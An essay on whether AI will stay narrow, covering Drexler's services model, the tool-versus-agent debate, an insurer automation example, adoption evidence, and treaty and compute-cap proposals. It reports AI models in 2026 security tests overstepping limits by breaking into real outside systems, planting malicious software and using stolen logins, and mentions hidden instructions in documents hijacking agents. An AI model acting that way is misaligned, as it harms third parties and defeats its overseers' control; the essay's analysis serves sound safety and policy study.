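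Elsewhere, specialised systems have survived. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of the software uses decades-old statistical methods with a small set of factors that people chose by hand, and none of it uses language models. Organisations keep the old methods largely because a simple formula is easier to check before it affects somebody's life. AlphaFold has survived because predicting a protein's shape depends on data that ordinary text doesn't contain.

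The evidence therefore supports Drexler's view of how AI systems are used more strongly than his view of what they are able to do. Many products are still narrow, but a growing number of them are general models in narrow roles that their owners could easily widen.

### Whether joined services become an agent

Drexler thought a system of services would behave very differently from a single agent. The services could compete and check one another's work, and people could inspect what passed between them even if they didn't understand what happened inside each one.

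Ngo replied that something has to decide which service does what. For a long project, this coordinator would need to understand the world broadly and make plans spanning months, so it would be much harder to constrain than the services under it. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once chief executives could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, shareholders would have little reason to keep paying them, and the AI might be left with an open-ended goal such as maximising the company's value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

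In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked why nobody would connect some services to make an AGI as soon as they could. Shah answered that a bounded planning service would not itself pursue long-term goals. Dai replied that a service asked for a plan to cure cancer might take only an hour, but its plan could still involve deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah conceded that the danger had moved into the plan. He thought the plan would be easier to inspect, but could not fully explain why.

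The agents of 2026 are evidence for Dai's view. A language model that produces one piece of text and stops is about as bounded as a service can be, but it becomes an agent once developers add scaffolding, the software that gives it memory and tools. Groups of agents can also do things that nobody planned. When Mollick asked a team of them to polish some virtual worlds, they wrote 87,000 words of rules, which did no harm. These cases show that joining services can produce an agent with very little extra engineering, though not that joined services will develop ambitions.

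### Tools and agents

The argument over whether anyone needs an agent predates Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for assuming that AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to choose. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He reasoned that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build even an AGI as a tool that only displayed its answers. Some people now want governments to require that AGI be built this way.

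Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is less safe than it sounds. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could tell from the sequence whether the protein would work. If its designers told it to offer only plans that people found convincing, it might learn to be convincing. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without human approval, as when a computer rearranges its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

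Automatic checks now answer part of the first objection, because people can trust a mathematical proof they don't understand once software has verified it, but few business plans can be checked this way. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same debate, adds that the AI itself is one of its owner's most useful resources, so a tool that looks for the best plan may recommend that its owner let it act.

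*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case against tool AIs, partly on economic grounds. Faster software does little for a trading system if a person still has to approve each trade, and that person may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests that paired people with computers, the people at first improved the computers' play, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

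Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to think about a question, gets more from the same computing power than one that can't. A medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear needs fewer patients for the same reason. Gwern adds a proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can act as a tool wherever taking action doesn't help. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when to stop, which often goes wrong in practice.

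Gwern acknowledges that law, or fear of rare disasters, could slow or stop the adoption of agents. So far, demand for them looks strong. OpenAI demonstrated Astra by having it book a tennis court, and the company's researchers now give agents work that would take a person most of a day. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that AI companies are making their models more agent-like because users want it.

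Drexler expected the services to include agents, as long as each had a stable, bounded task, so this demand doesn't refute his prediction. He doubted that anyone would gain much from an agent that had open-ended goals and rewrote itself. Most agents in 2026 still work on tasks that people give them and finish within hours or days. But the difference between bounded and open-ended tasks shrinks as tasks get longer. An agent that had to run a business profitably for a year would have a goal with hardly any natural limit. Drexler wrote that agents built to maximise money would be an especially difficult problem.

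### An insurer with ten services or one agent

An insurance company could automate its claims by giving each file to one agent or by dividing the work among ten services. The services would read the claim form, find the policy, check that it covers the damage, request missing documents, estimate the cost of repairs, look for signs of fraud, work out whether someone else is liable, calculate the payment, write to the customer and send the money.

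The services are easier to test. The company can run each one on thousands of old claims, and when a payment is wrong it can find the service that made the mistake. But mistakes add up along the chain. If each service is right 99% of the time and none of them corrects another, about 96 of every 1,000 claims will go wrong.

An agent might make twice as many mistakes at each step and still do better, because it sees the whole file and can notice when something doesn't fit. If it catches three quarters of its mistakes, about 49 claims in 1,000 will go wrong, compared with about 140 if it catches only a quarter. The agent's advantage therefore depends on how well it detects its own errors, which is one of the least reliable abilities of current models.

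The agent should do best on unusual claims. Suppose a burst pipe damages two flats and the builder sends one invoice for both. The repair service finds the invoice too high and the fraud service then flags the customer, even though an email in the file explains the invoice. An agent that had read the email could resolve this in seconds. If the insurer starts covering a new kind of damage, it may have to change several services, while the agent may only need to read the new policy.

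Specialised services have a security advantage over a single general agent. A dishonest customer could hide instructions to an AI system in an attached document. If the service that reads documents cannot send money, the hidden instructions can do only limited harm, but an agent that both reads the document and pays the claim might obey them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a computer security rule called least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. This rule is easy to apply when the work is divided among separate services.

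An agent can finish work faster than a specialised service that needs an employee to handle each case. If the software takes two minutes per claim and an employee spends 18 minutes moving the file along and approving the result, faster software can save at most a tenth of the time. To save more, the company has to take the employee out of the simple cases, and it will then want to do the same for harder ones.

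A sensible insurer would probably combine the two. An agent would handle the file and call on separate services for jobs like sending money, where a fixed limit could block any large payment. The insurer's AI would be narrow in use, since it would only process claims, but it would be fairly autonomous, and the model inside could do many other office jobs. This arrangement fits Drexler's description of services that coordinate other services, but it also includes the coordinator that worried Ngo.

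### Whether a bounded task keeps behaviour bounded

Drexler expected bounded tasks to restrain the systems that perform them. He wrote that a well-optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

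Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines these incidents and reports a fourth that the first review had missed. Each began as a security exercise in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

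Anthropic found that the models never pursued goals outside the exercise, and it found no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although in most reruns it continued. The testers had given each model a limited goal but set almost no limits on how to reach it. None of the instructions listed the systems that were part of the exercise, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

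Drexler's definition of a service includes limited resources as well as a limited task, so he could fairly reply that these models were not proper services. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But then most of the safety comes from the isolation, and the narrow task contributes much less than his theory suggests. A business cannot isolate an agent that has to deal with customers and suppliers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, that correcting the configuration would not have prevented, because testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 the internet access it used to take unauthorised actions.

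Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the original incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer limits help with some models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

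The conditions were unusual, because the exercises called for breaking into computers and the models ran without the safeguards that commercial versions have. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The account is also the company's own, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

Even so, an insurer's agent could go wrong in the same general way. If it were told to settle a claim quickly, it might find a password in a forwarded email and use it to look up the customer's medical records. That would be a serious breach of privacy, even though the agent's goal was as narrow as the insurer intended.

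### Whether slow adoption keeps AI narrow

Narayanan and Kapoor think caution and habit will limit the use of AI however capable the models become. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, and they expect the economic effects to take decades.

Reliability is one reason general systems may be used only as specialised services. A program can become superhuman at chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Mistakes in customer service or travel booking do less harm than crashes, but still enough that a company can't let an agent learn by making thousands of them.

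Tests can also give false confidence. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the illness first.

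Regulation and liability make such failures expensive for the companies responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the self-driving company Waymo, which expanded cautiously and now leads the field, with Cruise, which moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They believe Waymo succeeded partly because it was safer. A handful of companies is too few to prove this, but the reasoning is sound wherever victims can identify who harmed them and regulators can shut the offender down.

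Liability limits what AI does without supervision more than it limits the range of tasks AI does. An insurer can let AI draft letters, estimates and legal arguments if an employee signs each one. Liability could also start to favour agents. If an agent wrongly refused fewer claims than the staff did, lawyers would ask why the company still let people decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Gwern on human approval than their conclusions suggest. They agree that when a person has to approve every action, the approval usually becomes a formality or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect companies to rely on audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs instead, and they predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of most jobs. They leave out military uses, where Gwern sees some of the strongest pressure to remove people.

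#### What the adoption figures show

The best figure for Narayanan and Kapoor's case comes from an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers reported that AI had spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was a large purchase, whereas anyone can try a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how long people spent using each.

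These figures are more than two years old and predate most of the growth in agents. Spending has since risen very quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. This is much faster than the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

But adoption is fast where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would predict the least resistance. AI companies employ people who know the tools well, automatic tests catch many programming errors, and a failed experiment rarely leads to a lawsuit. Revenue also measures how much customers spend, which can rise steeply even if most of the use is in programming. In late 2026, the AI100 panel could still find no effect in macroeconomic data. A new survey of the share of working hours in which people use AI, broken down by occupation, would be more informative than revenue or the number of users. If that share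 had risen sharply in medicine and insurance as well as in software, reliability and liability would be weaker barriers than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own historical example also suggests that the barriers are temporary. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and managed people. If AI follows the same course, its use could stay narrow for decades and still broaden later. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe.

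AI might also spread faster than electricity did. A factory needed a new layout to benefit from electric motors, but an agent can use the same email, forms and databases as the employee it replaces. The main obstacle would then be knowledge that nobody has written down. At an insurer, this might include which builders pad their invoices or when a manager will accept an exception. An agent could learn some of this by working beside experienced staff, if it can retain what they teach it. Otherwise each company would have to write this knowledge down before handing over the work, which many would find slow and expensive.

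## Whether governments and companies could agree to stay with narrow AI

If models keep improving and customers want agents, AI will stay narrow only if people decide to stop it from becoming more general. Several groups have drafted plans for this. Most focus mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and they differ widely in how much general AI they would allow below that level.

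### What the proposals would forbid

The shortest proposal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists five Nobel laureates among them, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement has no thresholds or means of enforcement, and a company could comply with it while building AGI at the level of a capable person.

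Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the institute, wants to stop earlier. The essay *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and Aguirre would restrict systems that have all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would face no new rules. Aguirre would also accept a highly intelligent general system that only answered questions, or an assistant that acted independently on many tasks but was not very capable.

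In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes enforcing this partly through liability. Whoever builds or runs a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they weren't at fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would also license powerful systems and limit the computing used to build any model to 10^27 operations (single arithmetic steps) and the computing used to run it to 10^20 operations per second. No model had used 10^27 operations when Aguirre wrote in 2025, but at the growth rate described earlier, the largest are probably near or past that cap by now.

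In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent AI from causing human extinction for at least 20 years. The plan would ban superintelligence, AI that can break out of its developers' control, and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would need licences for less powerful general systems. Aguirre endorses the plan but expects it to need even more political will than his own proposal, because it would put all development of the most advanced AI under a single international body.

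The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has produced the most detailed text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models under supervision, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The treaty would also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and a technical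 body could let self-driving cars and medical systems exceed the training limits.

Two other proposals describe what to build instead. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, published a scenario in 2025 in which people in 2035 have powerful AI tools for science and medicine but still make the decisions. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a "Scientist AI" the same year. One part would suggest theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own, and it could check AI agents by estimating how likely their next action was to cause harm. It might cover every subject, so the proposal would limit AI's autonomy far more than its breadth. Neither proposal includes a way to stop others from building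 agents.

None of the bans is meant to keep AI narrow forever. Scher and colleagues expect theirs to last until researchers have solved the safety problems, which could take decades, and Aguirre would let people go further after a global debate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no earlier arms-control or environmental treaty with conditions for deciding that it had served its purpose and should end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken.

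### Two developers deciding whether to stop

Critics of a ban usually argue that each side would gain by breaking it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example with two rival countries, and the same reasoning applies to two companies. Each can pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to each developer, and control over the technology is worth 4 in total. If only one developer advances, it gets all the control. Otherwise they share it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a developer's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The expected payoff for a developer that advances alone is 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

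| Advancing always pays | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 0.6, B 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A 3.2, B 0.6 | A 1.0, B 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause doesn't solve it because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

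Now suppose both believe that one developer advancing alone is as dangerous as two racing, so that the 20% chance of catastrophe becomes 40%. Everything else stays the same.

| Restraint holds with trust | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 0.4, B 2.2 |
| **A advances** | A 2.2, B 0.4 | A 1.0, B 1.0 |

Now a developer does better by pausing if it expects the other to pause. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so fear that the other will race could be enough to start a race neither wants. With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust when the danger of advancing alone passes 34%. For pausing to be the better choice, each side must also be at least two-thirds sure that the other will pause.

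*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is already a game of trust. A government would race only if it thought superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that expected this might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race 1, while racing alone is worth 2 and pausing alone 0. (The paper's table prints those last two the wrong way round for the game it describes.) With these payoffs, a country would pause if it saw at least an 11% chance that its rival would pause too. The threshold in Gan's example is 67%. The difference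 comes entirely from the choice of payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values in his example.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad rivals must think losing control of AI would be before they would pause instead of racing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. By their formulas, two equal rivals who both expect the winner to take everything will race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, those thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if both rivals are less sure that superintelligence is possible, because a rival that races is then less certain to win.

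A gap between the rivals makes agreement harder in one respect, because the follower would give up a chance to overtake by pausing. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, it will agree to a mutual pause once losing control is 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower will agree only once losing control is 2.8 times as bad as winning is good. Finke cites an estimate that China's best models are about seven months behind America's, so under this model of the race, China would need to be more worried than the United States about losing control before it would pause.

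Governments' beliefs are much harder to establish. Roussel and colleagues infer from polls, expert statements and the creation of AI safety institutes that concern is growing. But one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, has since been rescinded, and two of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Scher and colleagues, who also want a ban, judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. An agreement could also fail if only one of the two countries was worried, since the first table would still describe the other's position.

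Two companies in the same country can escape this problem more easily, because their government can change the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty of more than 0.7 for advancing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did. Aguirre's liability rules would work this way. No court can impose such a penalty on countries, so an appendix to *Keep the Future Human* suggests that the United States stop first and warn that it may resume if others don't follow. Stopping first would show good faith, and the American lead would limit the risk of waiting. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

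### How long a cap on computing power would hold

Most of the proposals limit compute because regulators can count operations before a training run starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The weakness of such a cap is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models over time:

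equivalent compute after t years = cap × 3^t

After three years under a cap of 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations, or 2.7 × 10^27, when the cap was set. After ten years the factor would be about 59,000. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Finke accepts that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below what developers commonly use now, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

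#### Lowering the cap

Regulators could lower the cap as efficiency improved. To keep ability constant, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years and to 1.7 × 10^21 after ten. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in little more than a day. By then the rule would apply to small firms and university departments, and later to ordinary computers.

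Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately, but only for 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to extend the change. The draft restricts research mainly to avoid having to keep lowering the threshold. If nobody improved the algorithms, 10^24 operations would train about the same model in ten years as today. Scher and colleagues' *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that inspectors could check such a ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. But an idea can fit in a notebook, and counting skilled people will become less useful because AI agents now do a growing share of the work.

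#### Controlling chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas because so few companies can make them. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that etch them. MIRI's draft would give owners 120 days to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would require them to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations.

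The difficulty is finding existing chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to about 17 million H100s, by the Stanford estimate given earlier. If inspectors missed 0.1% of that capacity and somebody connected the missed chips in one place, the chips could pass 10^24 operations in less than a day and 10^26 in about ten weeks.

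Chips could also help to enforce the rules. Aguirre describes chips that report their location, refuse to connect to unapproved chips, or stop working when a licence runs out. He compares this to the way Apple locks a stolen phone, and says the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the treaty proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the required standard. Both could be right, because features that stop a thief may not stop a government with its own chip laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret, and they would use human inspectors until then.

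#### Verification

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring chips outside the monitoring system, detecting chips already outside it, and keeping monitored chips from leaving it. All three get harder as the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls, because more people can then afford enough of it.

A treaty might forbid training AI models but allow running existing ones, so inspectors in a monitored data centre would have to tell the two apart. They could measure power use, rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match, or limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Each check may reveal military or commercial secrets. According to research cited by Katzke and Futerman, arms-control treaties are rare because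 monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can reveal enough to endanger the other. Both writers think countries would accept this exposure to avoid a race to superintelligence, and could reduce it by keeping military AI in separate buildings.

Verification need not be perfect. In Gan's first game, a country would have no reason to cheat if it had a 32% chance of being caught in time for the other country to respond. But that chance gets harder to maintain during a pause if the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so a country that was behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated after two years. Inspectors would have less and less time to find a violation, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to either side. Halving the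 cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months. Gan compares his results with a plan for a five-year pause from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The exact dates depend on invented payoffs, but growth in compute would shorten the time available to catch a cheater whatever the payoffs were. A treaty could slow this by limiting chip production, as MIRI's draft allows.

### Telling narrow systems from general ones

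A rule that allows narrow AI and forbids AGI works well for AlphaFold or a self-driving car, since neither could do office work. It works badly for a hospital that uses a general model to write letters to patients. As with the refund chatbot, only the product is narrow, and the company that supplies the model may also sell it to a programmer who lets it work unsupervised overnight.

A regulator could apply the rule to the model, to the product or to each use. If the regulator judged the model by everything it could be made to do, the hospital would lose a useful service because of what others might do with the model. If it judged the product, the hospital could keep the service, but the developer could go on making the model more general and wait for the rules to change. Judging each use would require monitoring millions of customers. The developer could do some of this monitoring when the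 model runs on its own computers, but not after releasing the model for anyone to download. Aguirre would not exempt such open models, and would assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

The exceptions in MIRI's draft have a similar problem. The draft allows research on "scientific discovery" as long as it does not advance general abilities, but a system that made discoveries across many sciences would need most of the abilities the treaty is meant to prevent. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body, whose decisions either the United States or China could veto. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe general research as an application.

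Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because AI's civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and it will spread throughout the economy. They expect superintelligence to be easier to isolate, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. This argument was more convincing in 2024. The leading companies now sell their most advanced models as ordinary products, and those models do much of the work of building the next ones. A limit on the size of training runs could still separate future models from present ones, but it would divide them by how capable they are, and there would be general systems both above and below the limit.

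The spread of AI research agents also undermines an assumption in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI development much by themselves. They warned that once a model could automate much of that work, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the company's research tasks unaided, so a treaty signed today might need the stricter controls its drafters hoped to avoid.

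### Cloning, nuclear weapons and other restraint

People have sometimes declined to build what they probably could. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and reported cloning monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, and many countries forbid it. Aguirre adds that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. These cases show that a technology can remain unused for decades without inspectors in every laboratory.

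But cloning a person would bring little profit and no military advantage for many years, and most people find the idea repellent. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo in 2018 by editing the genes of human embryos, a court sent him to prison and other countries felt no pressure to copy him. A company that broke a ban on AGI, however, might take its competitors' customers within months, which would give those competitors a strong reason to break the ban too.

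Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they do bring power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them. The treaty can survive a few failures because one more nuclear state doesn't end deterrence. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. By their standard, an AI treaty would have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they use as a model.

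Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in their materials. Enriched uranium is hard to make and cannot be copied. The amount needed for a bomb does not shrink each year, while the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls about threefold. Chips are also scarce and physical, but a finished model is a file that a thief could copy in hours. Civilian reactors mostly use uranium far below weapons grade, but the same AI model can serve a hospital and an army.

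Other treaties show how much depends on verification. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were difficult to detect. Governments negotiating over AI might similarly cap large training runs, which they can detect, and leave out research on algorithms, which they mostly can't. Such an agreement would be easier to sign, but better algorithms would then make the cap less effective, as in the 27-fold calculation.

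### The politics of late 2026

The most prominent recent call for restraint came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reports that Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and that he warned AI might reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would in itself limit how capable or general AI becomes, since a company could meet all four with a very powerful model that people supervised. Of Aguirre's three properties, the compact mainly concerns autonomy, although a rule against AI improving itself without human direction would also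 slow the growth of ability. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

American opinion favours slower AI development. In an October poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). Neither result measures support for a particular ban.

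The Future of Life Institute's own 2025 poll comes closer. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. Polls like these also rarely mention the drawbacks of restricting AI, such as more expensive services or a Chinese lead, and support might fall if they did.

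Aguirre observes that AI companies often claim to favour reasonable regulation but almost always object to actual bills, as most did, publicly or privately, with SB 1047, a fairly mild Californian bill. Their plans also conflict with the proposed treaties. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft are both meant to prevent. Anthropic has $895 billion in spending commitments, which would be very hard to meet if governments froze its models at their present level. Opponents outside the industry argue that rival countries would benefit. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

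The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterm elections and those favouring AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), although the issue of AI seems to have decided few races outside some local contests. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, and a law that bound only American companies would leave the United States in the same position as a developer that pauses alone.

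## Specialised tools that make biological and cyber attacks easier

Most plans for restricting general AI would leave narrow systems legal, on the assumption that they are much safer. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, explicitly allows work on drug discovery. One argument against that assumption is that some very harmful acts take skill in only one field. Somebody who wanted to start an epidemic would need to know biology, but not law or accounting. A narrow AI system could supply that skill. If defences in the field improved more slowly than the tools for attack, AI could make a catastrophe more likely without coming close to AGI.

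Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies this reasoning to biological weapons, cyberattacks and dirty bombs. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. Even the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, agrees that AI need not be AGI to cause harm. But the conclusion may not hold if attacks take more than skill, if the system that supplies the skill turns out to be a general one, or if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

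### The 2022 toxicity experiment

The best-known evidence comes from researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, who were preparing for a security conference. Their software, MegaSyn, invents molecules that might work as medicines and normally avoids those likely to be poisonous. The researchers made it look for toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The team published its account in 2022 as a warning.

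Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity is only a computer's prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a tool, but not that the new substances were poisonous.

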